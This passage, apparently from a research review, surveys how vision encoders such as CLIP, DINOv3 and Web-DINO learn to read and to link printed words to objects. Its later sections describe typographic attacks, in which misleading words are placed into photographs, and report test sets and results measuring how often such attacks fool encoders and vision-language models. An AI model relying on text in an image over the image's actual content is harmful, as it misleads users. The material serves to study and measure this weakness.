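CLIP's lead over Web-DINO shrank from 13 points to 4, mostly because Web-DINO kept improving while CLIP did not. Across all 16 sets, Web-DINO was slightly ahead from 5 billion parameters upwards (52.8% against 52.5%). At the largest size, it was also well ahead on questions about depth, counting and spatial layout.

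The gap was larger than the 4-point average on OCRBench, which tests text recognition most directly of the four. The 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO scored 23.6% there, and CLIP scored 32.1%. Longer training closed this gap too. After processing 8 billion images, or about four passes over the same collection, Web-DINO reached 36.4% on OCRBench and averaged 39.4% across the four sets. Fan and colleagues report that it then matched a CLIP of the same size on text and charts.

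The extra training improved Web-DINO's reading but made it worse at two other tasks. Between 2 billion and 8 billion training images, the accuracy of a linear classifier that assigns each pixel to a category fell from 49.1% to 42.1%, and the error of a similar test for estimating depth rose from 0.380 to 0.491.

Web-MAE beat Web-DINO on text and charts at every size they shared, by 2.5 to 3.5 points. Training a model to reconstruct pixels may preserve the fine strokes of letters and lines better than training it to match crops. Nearly all of the advantage came from OCRBench and ChartQA, a set of questions about charts. At 5 billion parameters, Web-MAE scored 33.8% on ChartQA, ahead of both Web-DINO (27.0%) and CLIP (30.0%). On TextVQA it was a point behind Web-DINO. Its average over all 16 test sets was also lower from 2 billion parameters upwards, so the benefit was specific to some kinds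 of text. Models trained with the two image-only objectives learn different things from the same images, so results for one should not be assumed to apply to the other.

As Web-DINO grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, its score on text and charts rose by a third, but its linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, which tests object recognition, rose only from 84.7% to 86.0%. Judging these models by ImageNet alone would miss most of the improvement.

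Increasing the model's size also made little difference when the researchers trained Web-DINO on ImageNet. Across models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the average over the 16 sets of questions stayed between 46.0% and 46.4%, and accuracy on text and charts stayed near 20%. A larger network trained with the image-only objective can therefore learn to read only if its training images are suitable.

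### Selecting images that contain text

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects, while web images often include signs, labels and diagrams. To test whether such images were the source of Web-DINO's reading ability, Fan and colleagues used a small vision-language model to select images with text. A light filter kept the 50.3% of images that contained any readable text. A heavy filter kept only the 1.3%, or about 26 million, that showed charts, tables or documents. They trained a separate 2-billion-parameter Web-DINO on each set for 2 billion examples, so training went through the heavily filtered set about 77 times.

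| Test | CLIP, all images | Web-DINO, all images | Web-DINO, light filter | Web-DINO, heavy filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 32.8% | 23.3% | 31.4% | 47.5% |
| OCRBench | 32.9% | 15.6% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| TextVQA | 52.6% | 49.2% | 51.3% | 52.8% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 26.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% | 32.0% |
| Average of the four | 36.1% | 26.8% | 33.2% | 40.4% |

Changing the images made a larger difference than changing the objective. Switching from Web-DINO to CLIP on all the images added 9.3 points, while keeping Web-DINO and applying the heavy filter added 13.6 points. The filtered model's lead over CLIP came from charts and documents, the kinds of images the filter selected, and it still scored lower than CLIP on OCRBench.

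CLIP did not train on the filtered images, so these runs don't show which objective would lead to better reading if both used them. The heavy filter also lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMVP, a test of fine visual differences, from 37.3% to 21.3%, and its score on text and charts (34.5%) was still slightly below CLIP's. The 2-billion-parameter model lost only 2 points on general questions and none on MMVP.

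The light filter raised the average over all 16 sets by 2.6 points, but more than a third of that gain came from MathVista, a set of mathematical questions. The MathVista score rose from 15.9% to 31.4% with the light filter, then fell to 14.5% with the heavy filter. A change that large in both directions is more likely to be noise or an error than an effect of the images, so the overall averages should be read with some caution.

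### Reconciling the two studies

Liu and colleagues found that training with captions gives a clear advantage in reading text, while Fan and colleagues found that image-only training can match it. The results differ mostly because the studies trained at different scales. Liu and colleagues trained Base-sized encoders on 200 million examples, counting repeats. Fan and colleagues' smallest encoders had a billion parameters and saw ten times as many examples, and CLIP was still far ahead at that scale. Its advantage faded only as the models grew further or trained for longer.

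The image-only objectives also differed. Web-DINO's loss includes DINOv2's term for spreading out embeddings, which the original DINO lacks. The term may have helped Web-DINO learn to read, but neither study isolates its effect.

The choice of test also affects how large the gap between encoders appears. Half of Liu and colleagues' reading score comes from TextVQA, where encoders that read poorly can still do surprisingly well. Fan and colleagues found that the largest ready-made DINOv2 scored only about 5% on OCRBench but 46% on TextVQA, so much of the TextVQA score must come from something other than the encoder's ability to read. This narrows the range of TextVQA scores, so a small gap can correspond to a large difference in what two encoders can recognise.

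Liu and colleagues found no difference on documents and charts, which still conflicts with the larger study, where CLIP led by 14 points on ChartQA among the smallest models. Perhaps neither of Liu and colleagues' encoders had trained enough to read the small print in charts, which would leave no difference to measure. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different questions and language models.

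In both studies, the effect of the objective on reading depends on scale and on the training images. The claim that captions teach a model to read fits small models trained on ordinary web images fairly well, but it fits poorly for a 7-billion-parameter model after four passes over 2 billion such images.

### When the encoder keeps training

Fan and colleagues froze their encoders before testing them, but many recent vision-language models keep training the encoder along with the rest of the system. Brown and colleagues examined how much of the original objective's effect remains in that case. They trained the same 0.4-billion-parameter encoder in four ways: caption matching, DINOv2-style self-supervision, and two methods that predict a caption's words. They then trained each encoder further, together with a new language model, on text and captioned images.

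With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the four systems' scores on text and charts ranged from 39.8% with the image-only encoder to 40.3% with the caption-matching one. With a 4-billion-parameter language model, the image-only encoder did better than the caption-matching one (41.5% against 40.3%). An encoder with no separate training did best with both language models, at about 43.5%. Its system had the same total computing budget and could spend all of it on joint training.

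The result shows that the first objective can make little difference to reading scores after later training on captions. Every encoder in this experiment eventually learned from captions, so the result doesn't show that image-only training teaches reading as well as caption matching does. The caption-matching encoder scored only 36.6% when the researchers kept it frozen. They did not test a frozen image-only encoder, so the gap before joint training is unknown.

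### Reading through a language model

A trained language model can read legible text without the word–object alignment that a typographic attack on zero-shot classification needs. Web-DINO's success on questions about text therefore doesn't show that it is as vulnerable to typographic attacks as CLIP.

Two imaginary encoders illustrate the difference. Encoder A represents the apple with the "iPod" note as *f* + *d*, where *f* represents the apple and *d* is the change caused by the note, which moves the representation towards those of iPod photographs. Encoder B stores *f* and *d* separately, as the two halves of a longer list, (*f*, *d*). An adapter can add B's halves together, so the language model can receive the same input from both encoders and give the same answers.

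As classifiers, the two behave differently. In encoder B, pictures without lettering have zeros in the second half, and so do the directions for "apple" and "iPod", (*a*, 0) and (*p*, 0). The note's contribution to the choice between them is

(0, *d*) · (*p* − *a*, 0) = 0.

The note can never change B's label, however clearly B represents the word. In encoder A, the note contributes *d* · (*p* − *a*), which can be large enough to change the label from "apple" to "iPod". Scores on questions about text could not distinguish these encoders, because the adapter and the language model learn whatever translation each encoder's output requires.

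*Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) found that 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO, Web-MAE and CLIP models all recognise printed words. Of these, only CLIP clearly links the words to photographs of what they name, although a 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO does so to some extent. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter Web-DINO groups words by spelling rather than meaning, unlike the largest DINOv3 models.

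Fan and colleagues report that Web-DINO becomes more "aligned" with language models as it trains on more images. They measured this alignment by comparing Web-DINO's embeddings of pictures with Llama's representations of the pictures' captions, as in tests of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This doesn't compare a printed word with the object it names, so it gives no direct evidence about the "iPod" note.

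The language model also receives more of the encoder's output than a zero-shot classifier does. Fan and colleagues passed it a grid of 576 vectors covering the whole image, while a classifier usually uses a single summary vector. The vectors for patches containing text could encode the words even if those words have little effect on the summary vector.

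## Where the ability to read comes from

Fan and colleagues improved an image-only model's ability to read by changing only its training images, so captions are not the only possible source of that ability. Captions are still an obvious source for CLIP, because web captions often contain words that also appear in the picture.

### Captions that repeat the picture

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat text from their images in LAION-2B, a public collection of about 2 billion images and captions from the web. Text-recognition software found text in 54.6% of the images. In a third of all image-caption pairs, the caption contained at least one word from the image, spelled identically. Lin and colleagues call these parrot captions.

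Part of the reason is how LAION's builders chose the pairs. They used OpenAI's CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded any pair that scored below 0.28. Lin and colleagues tested how much text in the images affects this score by painting over it. The mean score for images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.297 when the text was removed. Painting over randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326, so about three quarters of the drop came from losing the words rather than from damage to the picture.

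The full drop is about two thirds of the average image's margin over the 0.28 cut-off. The filter is therefore more likely to keep pairs whose captions repeat the text in the image, and models trained on LAION-2B learn from data selected partly through an earlier model's ability to read. Parrot captions also occur without such a filter. In CC12M, a collection built with fixed rules instead of CLIP scores, 6% of caption words appeared in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B.

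Lin and colleagues tested whether these captions teach reading by training models on different subsets of LAION-2B, each with 3 million pairs. They tested object recognition with CLIP and reading with BLIP, a related model that can also answer questions. After training BLIP on each subset, they trained it further on each reading task. The last column shows how often BLIP found the right image for a caption in TextCaps, a dataset whose captions often mention text in the picture.

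| Training pairs | CLIP, ImageNet accuracy | BLIP, TextVQA accuracy | BLIP, TextCaps retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.1% | 15.4% | 56.3% |
| No text in the images | 16.2% | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| Text in every image | 5.2% | 19.1% | 70.1% |
| Text in every image, none of it in the caption | 13.2% | 14.0% | 38.1% |
| Text in every image, including at least 30% of the caption's words | 2.9% | 19.3% | 67.3% |

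Every image in the fourth row's subset contained text, but BLIP trained on it read only slightly better than BLIP trained on images with no text. Its reading improved when the captions repeated the words in the images. So for models trained on captions, having the text in the captions matters more than having it in the images.

In a separate test with CLIP, raising the share of repeated words in the captions did not steadily improve its ability to match printed words to typed ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because captions that only repeat the text tend to be shorter. The training sets were also small, and the CLIP models trained on them were poor at recognising objects.

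Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, ran a much larger test at Apple. They trained CLIP models with the same architecture, batch size and number of steps, but on different selections from 1.1 billion pairs. For one model, they filtered out all images containing text, about 40% of the total. They then added to each ImageNet test image the name of a wrong category that CLIP easily confuses with the right one. Accuracy on these images was 35.7% without the filter and 68.8% with it. The filter also raised accuracy slightly on the unaltered images, from 68.7% to 70.8%.

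This is strong evidence that caption matching does not by itself make a model vulnerable to misleading words. Both models trained with the same objective, and removing images with text prevented most of the errors. Blurring the text instead of removing the images helped less, possibly because the captions still repeated the words, so any lettering the detector missed could still teach the model to read.

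### Reading appears late in training

Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, investigated when CLIP learns to read. They trained Base-sized models on DataComp-1B, a collection of 1.4 billion web images and captions, and saved each one at 32 points during training. To test the models, they used an image generator to make two pictures for each of 3,000 captions, one showing the scene and one containing the caption as written text. They counted a model as able to read a written caption if it ranked the matching typed caption first.

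Object recognition improved steadily from the start. Reading scores stayed low until the models had processed about 200 million examples, then rose sharply, eventually to over 70%. The rise came at about the same point whether the planned training run was 256 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion examples long. Park and colleagues also tested 114 public CLIP models with various architectures and training sets. Among these models, reading ability appeared at around 40% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

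They suggest that the contrastive loss favours learning general recognition before reading. This fits the calculation with the four book covers, where most of the reduction in loss came from recognition.

The change may be less sudden than it looks. An image's similarity to the right caption can rise steadily, but the score doesn't change until that similarity exceeds the image's similarity to every wrong caption. In the longest run, the model was also saved only once every 40 million examples, so a gradual change could look sudden. A model can learn to read before it recognises objects well. Lin and colleagues' CLIP models learned to match printed words when every training image contained text, even though their ImageNet accuracy was 13% or less. The order in which a model learns the two abilities probably depends on how much each can reduce the loss for a given set of captions.

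The timing may also affect how we interpret the controlled comparison of CLIP and DINO by Liu, Zhang and colleagues. They also used images from DataComp, and they stopped training after 200 million examples, counting repeats. If the ability to read appears at the same point in their training, their CLIP was only beginning to read when they tested it, which could explain why it had no advantage over DINO on documents and charts.

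Park and colleagues also asked the models to match each written caption to the picture of the scene it described. This ability appeared later and remained weak. The Base-sized model ranked the right picture first about 10% of the time after more than a billion examples, and a larger model did so about 20% of the time. The researchers think this is because CLIP's loss never directly compares one image with another.

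### A word's look and its meaning

CLIP can read nonsense words. In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) made images of random strings of three to eight letters and asked CLIP to find the matching typed string among 20,000. It chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 76% for real words. It had probably never seen most of these strings, so it must have learned something general about letters.

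In the same study, Materzyńska and colleagues ran an early test of word–object alignment, using only the image encoder to match photographs with images of category names. The right name came first for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs (chance is 0.1%) and 15.6% of photographs of places (chance is about 0.3%). The image encoder alone therefore links words to objects, although the link looked fairly weak in this test.

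Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, examined how CLIP-style models process a word's appearance and meaning. They used pairs of synonyms that look different and pairs of words that look alike but differ in meaning. "Torch" and "flashlight" would be a pair of the first kind, and "torch" and "touch" a pair of the second. A layer that represents meaning should place the synonyms close together and separate the look-alikes.

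Wang and Ma also measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe how its representations vary. In the early layers, appearance and meaning compete. In later layers, the intrinsic dimension falls and the model distinguishes meanings better, but mostly because it gets better at telling similar spellings apart. Words with different meanings become clearly separated only in the final block. In Wang and Ma's account, most layers treat a word as a visual texture. They report that further training of the final block alone made the model harder to mislead with text.

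Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, are more positive about how well CLIP represents meaning. They found that its image encoder represents the meaning of printed text separately from the font, and preserves relations between meanings almost as well as its text encoder does. The two studies are compatible if meaning appears only at the end, because a model's output comes after its final block.

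Wang and Ma also tested DINOv2 and found that the meaning of a word placed over an image did not affect the model's predictions. In 2025, it was therefore reasonable to think that only models trained with captions learn what printed words mean.

### How to measure what a printed word means

DINOv3 is the main evidence against that view. Gjølbye and colleagues tested it in October 2026 using the word directions described earlier. For a word *w*, the direction is

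*τ*(*w*) = (1/96) Σₛ [ *f*(*x*ₛ + *w*) − *f*(*x*ₛ + *w̃*ₛ) ] − *m*.

Here *f* is the encoder, *x*ₛ + *w* is background photograph *s* with the word printed on it, and *x*ₛ + *w̃*ₛ is the same photograph with the lettering scrambled. The vector *m* is the average of the first part of the formula over the whole vocabulary.

The researchers scrambled the lettering by splitting its shape into waves and shifting each wave by a random amount. This left a patch of texture with the same position, size and colour as the word, but no letters. Subtracting the patch's embedding removes most of the effect of the background and of covering part of it. Each word appeared on the same 96 photographs in the same combinations of font, size, colour and position, so these could not bias the comparison between words.

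Subtracting *m* removes what all the words have in common, mainly that they are words. This shared part was 93% of the average squared length of the differences in the largest DINOv2 model and 27% in CLIP. DINOv2 therefore responds to printed words in much the same way whichever word is printed. The earlier CLIP study did not subtract the shared part, which may explain why its matches between photographs and category names looked so weak.

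The vocabulary contained 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words. To check whether similar spelling explained the results, the researchers compared the letter overlap between related words with that between random pairs of the same lengths, and found it nearly the same. They used an untrained transformer as a baseline.

The test of word–object alignment uses 200 category names from ImageNet. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories gets a direction, which is the average embedding of its photographs minus the average over all categories. For each of the 200 names, the test ranks the 1,000 directions by their similarity to the name's word direction. It uses no text encoder and no trained mapping between words and photographs, so a high rank for the matching category means that the image encoder itself aligns the two.

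The fourteen models were four sizes of DINOv3, three of DINOv2, three masked autoencoders, Web-DINO-1B, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and the untrained transformer. The table shows, for ten of these models, how often the right answer was among the ten nearest candidates.

| Model | One-letter variant | Synonym | Country's capital | Category named by the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 65.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
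| DINOv3-L | 82.0% | 1.3% | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| DINOv3-H | 60.7% | 6.0% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 62.0% | 10.0% | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| Web-DINO-1B | 54.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 2.0% |
| DINOv2-G | 36.7% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.5% |
| MAE-H | 55.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| CLIP-B | 85.3% | 20.0% | 55.0% | 85.5% |
| SigLIP2-B | 94.7% | 6.0% | 18.3% | 63.0% |
| Untrained transformer | 33.3% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

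For "germany", the two nearest words in DINOv3-H were "berlin" and "vienna". In DINOv2-G they were "meatloaf" and "gatorade".

DINOv3-H scored 60% on capitals and CLIP scored 55%, but this difference is too small to rank DINOv3-H above CLIP, since the test had only 60 countries and the standard error is about 6 percentage points. When the researchers reversed the test and looked for the country from its capital, both large DINOv3 models scored lower and CLIP scored higher. The gap between 60% and 0%, however, is far too large to be chance, and all of these models except CLIP and SigLIP 2 were trained without captions.

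SigLIP 2 scored best on one-letter variants but did poorly on capitals, the same pattern as DINOv3-L. Synonyms were hard for all the vision models, while language models given the words as typed text found 69% to 74% of them.

DINOv3-H's alignment between words and objects did not come from writing in the test photographs. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only photographs without detectable text, the average similarity between a word and its category fell only from 0.234 to 0.230.

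The alignment also appeared late in the network. In CLIP, the right category was among the ten nearest for 5.5% of names after the second-to-last layer and for 85.5% after the last. In DINOv3-H, the figure rose from 5% to 64.5% over the last four of its 32 layers. This supports Wang and Ma's finding that meaning emerges at the end, and extends it to a model trained without captions. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that certain attention heads in CLIP carry the text to the class token, but information about the letters can evidently reach the token before the alignment with objects appears.

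### What captions add to an image-only model

Gjølbye and colleagues then further trained ten of the image-only models to match photographs with captions. They excluded every photograph with detectable text, so the models could not learn what a printed word meant by finding it in a caption. One set of runs used written captions, and another used the same captions converted to synthetic speech.

Only DINOv3-H changed much. The researchers tested it with four images of each word, which made the task harder. Its success rate at finding synonyms rose from about 2% to 11% after training on written captions and to 8% after training on speech. It also grouped nouns by category better, but found fewer capitals. That drop is weak evidence of harm because, after training on written captions, it was smaller than the variation between different choices of the four images.

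The other nine models barely changed, so training them to match captions did not teach them what printed words mean. That training used only about 1.4 million examples, though, compared with CLIP's 12.8 billion. DINOv3-H may have improved because the captions made information it already contained easier to recover, but Gjølbye and colleagues cannot rule out that it learned something new.

They also limit their claims about what DINOv3 understands. They tested single words, not sentences, and did not test whether the models follow written instructions or make errors because of them. In another experiment, they printed two clues together, such as "input" and "sound" for "microphone". Only CLIP showed a statistically reliable benefit from having both clues. The large DINOv3 models seemed to use the more specific clue but not the broader one.

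The researchers do not know how DINOv3 learned what words mean. It may have learned from images where words appear near the things they name, as on shop signs and packaging. Materzyńska and colleagues suggested this as the reason CLIP confuses words with objects. It may instead have learned from images where related words appear together, such as "Germany" and "Berlin" on a poster or map. A model could then learn that two words are related, much as language models do, without seeing what either refers to. DINOv3's training images came mainly from Instagram, where both kinds of image are common.

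Image-only models may learn partly from the objects around a word, which would help less with abstract words because they have no object to photograph. DINOv3-H found a synonym for 14 of 75 concrete words but only 3 of 75 abstract ones, and DINOv3-7B found one for 17 and 5. CLIP showed no such gap, with 15 and 17. These numbers are small, though, and the models could still have learned capitals from words that appear together.

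### Objective, captions, images or scale

Caption matching seems to make word–object alignment much easier to learn, although DINOv3-H learned it without captions. CLIP-B has strong alignment with 12 layers, while the image-only models of the same size have none. CLIP-B and the image-only models were trained on different images, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of CLIP-B's advantage comes from the objective.

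The content of the captions matters at least as much as their use in training. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, BLIP barely learned to read when the captions left out the words in the images. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, training CLIP on images without text removed most of its weakness to misleading words. Matching images with captions therefore teaches a model to read only when the captions repeat the text in the images.

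The training images matter for image-only models too, but it is less clear what they need to contain. Web-DINO-1B trained on 2 billion web images and showed no sign of learning what words mean, even though it has more and wider layers than DINOv3-H. DINOv3's Instagram images might be better for learning what words mean, but Meta also trained DINOv3 differently.

Within the DINOv3 family, the score for capitals rises with model size, from 0% for Base to 12% for Large and 60% for Huge. All three were trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model, so DINOv3-H may have needed a much larger teacher to reach its score. This could also explain why Web-DINO-1B, which had no such teacher, did worse despite its size. But having a larger teacher does not explain why DINOv3-H aligns words with objects about twice as well as the teacher does.

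On present evidence, the captions are the best explanation for reading in CLIP, and some combination of images and scale is the best explanation for word meaning in DINOv3. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train both kinds of model on the same photographs and change only the words in them. There could be three versions of the training set:

- In the first, every photograph keeps its original words.
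- In the second, photographs swap all their words with one another, so "Germany" and "Berlin" stay together but no longer appear with German scenes.
- In the third, each word moves to a random photograph by itself, which also separates "Germany" from "Berlin".

If an image-only model learns meaning from the surroundings, it should lose its word–object alignment in the second version. If it learns relations from neighbouring words, it should still find capitals in the second version but not in the third.

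The caption-trained models would need two sets of captions, one that mentions the words now in the image and one that describes only the scene. With the first set, alignment could remain even in the third version, because the printed word "tiger" and photographs of tigers would still share a word in their captions. With the second, alignment should disappear when the link between words and scenes does. The experiment would also need repeating at several model sizes, since a Base-sized image-only model might show no alignment in any version.

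Training three versions of image-only models with billions of parameters would be expensive. It would be cheaper to start by measuring word directions in Fan and colleagues' larger Web-DINO models, including the versions trained on images selected for their text. Karki and colleagues found some alignment at 7 billion parameters. If the 2-billion-parameter models show more alignment when more of their training images contain text, the images would be a more likely cause than model size alone.

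## Measuring typographic attacks on encoders

The word–object alignment that Gjølbye and colleagues measured makes an attack on zero-shot classification possible, but their score doesn't measure how often one would work. Researchers test that by putting wrong words into pictures of known objects and counting how often the encoder's answer changes.

### How a small difference flips an answer

CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100, then converts them into probabilities with the same softmax it uses in training. Suppose the picture of the apple with its note has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of an iPod" and 0.24 to "a photo of an apple". The exponents are 26 and 24, so the iPod caption is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. The probabilities are therefore about 88% and 12%.

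If the plain apple had scored 0.26 for "apple" and 0.24 for "iPod", the note would have reversed those percentages by changing the difference between the two scores by 0.04. A very small change in the embedding can therefore produce an answer that looks confident.

The probabilities also depend on which captions the user supplies. If the user adds "an apple with a note that says iPod" and it scores 0.27, that caption gets 71% and "iPod" falls to 26%. The picture then no longer counts as a successful attack, although its embedding has not changed.

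### The test sets

The first test sets were photographs of household objects with handwritten notes on them. Two small sets from 2022 are still in use. Researchers call one "Disentangling", after the study by Materzyńska and colleagues that introduced it, and the other "PAINT", after a defence.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, thought these datasets were too small, so they made a larger one, RTA-100. They put a handwritten tag on each object naming a different object (a frisbee labelled "pen", for instance) and photographed it from between 10 centimetres and 2 metres away. They chose the tag colour, pen colour and lettering style at random beforehand.

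| Test set | Images | Objects | Wrong words | How the text gets into the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangling | 171 to 180, depending on the source | 19 or 20 | 8 | handwritten notes |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 | handwritten notes |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | handwritten tags |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 | handwritten notes |
| ImageNet-100-Text-D | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | an image-editing model |

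Adding text by computer takes much less work. Azuma and Matsui made attacked versions of ten standard datasets by printing a wrong category name on each image in a random position, font, colour and size (20 to 40 points on an image 224 pixels wide). The average accuracy of a Base-sized CLIP over the ten datasets fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. On the three sets of photographs that existed then, the same model scored between 43% and 50%. A detector built on CLIP, which has to name the objects inside given boxes, was just as easy to mislead, and its score on COCO fell from 65.5 to 25.0.

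Printed overlays look pasted on, and sticky notes are only one way words appear in the world. To address both problems, in November 2026 Liu, Ye and colleagues used an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to add a wrong category name next to the object in each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The name appears as a neon sign, speech balloon, street sign, billboard, engraved plate, three-dimensional lettering or watermark. The model sometimes misspells the word, which probably makes the test a little easier.

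Five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B averaged 57.7% on these scenes, compared with 81.5% on clean photographs. The two figures come from different 100-category selections of ImageNet, so the 24-point drop is approximate. The same models averaged 55.1% on both RTA-100 and PAINT and 45.6% on Disentangling. Text that fits into the scene misleads these models about as often as a handwritten tag does.

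### Ninety-nine encoders and a sticky note

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison of encoders. Nine people used their own phones to photograph objects at home, in shops and on the street, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Some of the words, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter to a self-driving car.

The researchers made two edited copies of each photograph. In one, they painted over the writing in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced the writing with the same word in a standard computer font. The painted-over copy is a better control than a photograph with no note, because any difference in accuracy must come from the writing.

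The encoder matches each image to one of two captions, one for the object and one for the written word, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers averaged 32 phrasings of each caption. Across 99 encoders, accuracy averaged 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word than with the blank note, and 36 points lower with the printed word.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a reliable substitute for real ones, which is mostly right for encoders. Among models that scored over 90% on the blank notes, handwriting caused errors on 359 photographs on average, and the synthetic, printed version also caused errors on 341 of those. But print caused errors on another 154 where handwriting did not, so synthetic tests overstate the danger from a handwritten note. The results matched less closely for vision-language models, where print caused errors on only 201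 of the 325 photographs on which handwriting did.

The average of 26 points also hides an enormous range, from no drop at all to 67 points.

### Same objective, different training images

The encoders in the table are all Base-sized vision transformers with 16-pixel patches. All except SigLIP were trained with CLIP's loss. CommonPool is an unfiltered collection of web images and captions, and researchers have made several filtered versions of it.

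| Training data | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 98.6% | 58.7% | 35.4% |
| LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| CommonPool, filtered with CLIP | 98.5% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| CommonPool, filtered by caption text | 98.4% | 91.8% | 85.1% |
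| WebLI (SigLIP) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

Among models with the same loss and architecture, accuracy on the handwritten words ranges from 40% to 92%. The three CommonPool models trained on about 1.3 billion examples each and OpenAI's on nearly ten times as many, so the training images are not the only cause. The three CommonPool models can be compared with one another, and among them, filtering with CLIP, which keeps the pairs that OpenAI's model scores as most similar, lowered accuracy by 17.6 points compared with no filter. The same filter lowered accuracy by 17.1 points in a larger model trained on about 13 billion examples.

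Westerhoff and colleagues think that the filter passes on the filtering model's weakness. Lin and colleagues' results on parrot captions also suggest this. The caption-text filter, which keeps captions that mention ImageNet categories, did not cause the same harm.

The amount of training matters as much. With unfiltered CommonPool data, models trained on about 13 million or 128 million examples lost almost nothing when the word appeared. The model trained on 1.3 billion lost 9 points, and the one trained on 13 billion lost 25. The models trained on more examples were also larger, so training length was not the only difference between them. Still, the pattern fits the study by Park and colleagues, in which CLIP models began to read after about 200 million examples.

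Thirteen of the 99 encoders are small-scale models of this kind. Their accuracy changed by less than 2 points, which lowers the average drop. Among the encoders that recognised over 90% of the objects beside a blank note, accuracy averaged about 69% when the note had handwritten words on it, a drop of roughly 30 points.

### Architecture, patches and SigLIP

OpenAI's CLIP models are among the most vulnerable at every size. Their vision transformers averaged 43.6% accuracy on the handwritten words, and their convolutional networks averaged 35.8%. Most of the early work on typographic attacks used these models, so it probably overstates how vulnerable caption-trained encoders are in general. Across all 99 models, Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its accuracy under attack.

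They also report that encoders with smaller patches are easier to fool. Their table for LAION-2B doesn't separate patch size from model size, but the full results include Base-sized models with both 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches for each of six training sets. In five of the six, the model with smaller patches did worse, by between 5 and 21 points. With LAION-400M, it did 5 points better. Smaller patches presumably make small lettering easier to read.

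Google's SigLIP models look considerably safer than CLIP, scoring between 81% and 90% on the handwritten words. But Google trained them on its own dataset, WebLI, which no CLIP model in the test used.

Westerhoff and colleagues tried to remove this difference by comparing two SigLIP models with two CLIP models, all trained on the same multilingual dataset. SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%. The gap comes almost entirely from the larger pair, where the handwritten word lowered SigLIP's score by 25 points and CLIP's by 36. In the smaller pair, SigLIP lost 21 points and CLIP 18. With only two pairs and opposite results, the comparison is weak evidence that the yes-or-no loss explains SigLIP's higher average.

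Among other caption-trained encoders, a large CLIPA model (trained with a cheaper version of CLIP's recipe) scored 75%, and the ConvNeXt models, which are modern convolutional networks, scored 59% to 72%. SigLIP 2 was not in the test, but it may still have some weakness. Gjølbye and colleagues measured its average similarity between printed names and photographs at 0.184, compared with 0.237 for CLIP.

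### When a language model reads the embedding

Westerhoff and colleagues gave vision-language models the same choice as a multiple-choice question. The LLaVA models they tested use one of OpenAI's weakest encoders, which scores only 33.9% by itself. LLaVA scored 58% with language models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and 85% with one of 34 billion. The encoder has the same design and training in all three, so most of the improvement must come from the rest of the system. Larger LLaVA models were also better at answering questions about text, so a model that reads text better isn't necessarily misled by it more often.

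However, large models can still be vulnerable. A Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored 71%. The handwritten word lowered GPT-4o's score by under 3 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 8, but both are now old models. Adding the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question made almost no difference.

Replacing the encoder did not help either. A CLIPA encoder scores 74.8% by itself, more than twice the score of the encoder it replaced, but a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA trained with it scored 45.5% on the handwritten words, compared with 54.7% for the original. Part of this gap is a general loss of quality, since the new system also did worse with blank notes (89.7% against 97.2%). The writing lowered both systems' scores by about the same amount, 44 points for the new one and 42 for the original.

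This was one attempt with one small language model and no tuning, so it doesn't show that the encoder never matters. One possible reason is that a language model needs only legible text, which a more robust encoder may pass on just as clearly.

*QuISE* (2026) offers some evidence that such systems respond to what the word means. It tested two vision-language models on 600 attacked pictures with questions. Some edits changed only the look of the attack text, by blurring, rotating or shrinking it or by changing its font or contrast. Others changed its meaning, for example by replacing "pen" with "object" or with meaningless characters. The paper concludes that meaning is the main factor. Two of the edits to the meaning removed the text, which would weaken any attack, so the replacements are more informative.

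### Which words work on which pictures

In SCAM, accuracy fell steadily as the note with the writing on it took up more of the picture. The effect of position is harder to judge from these test sets, because they either fix the position or choose it at random and don't report results by position.

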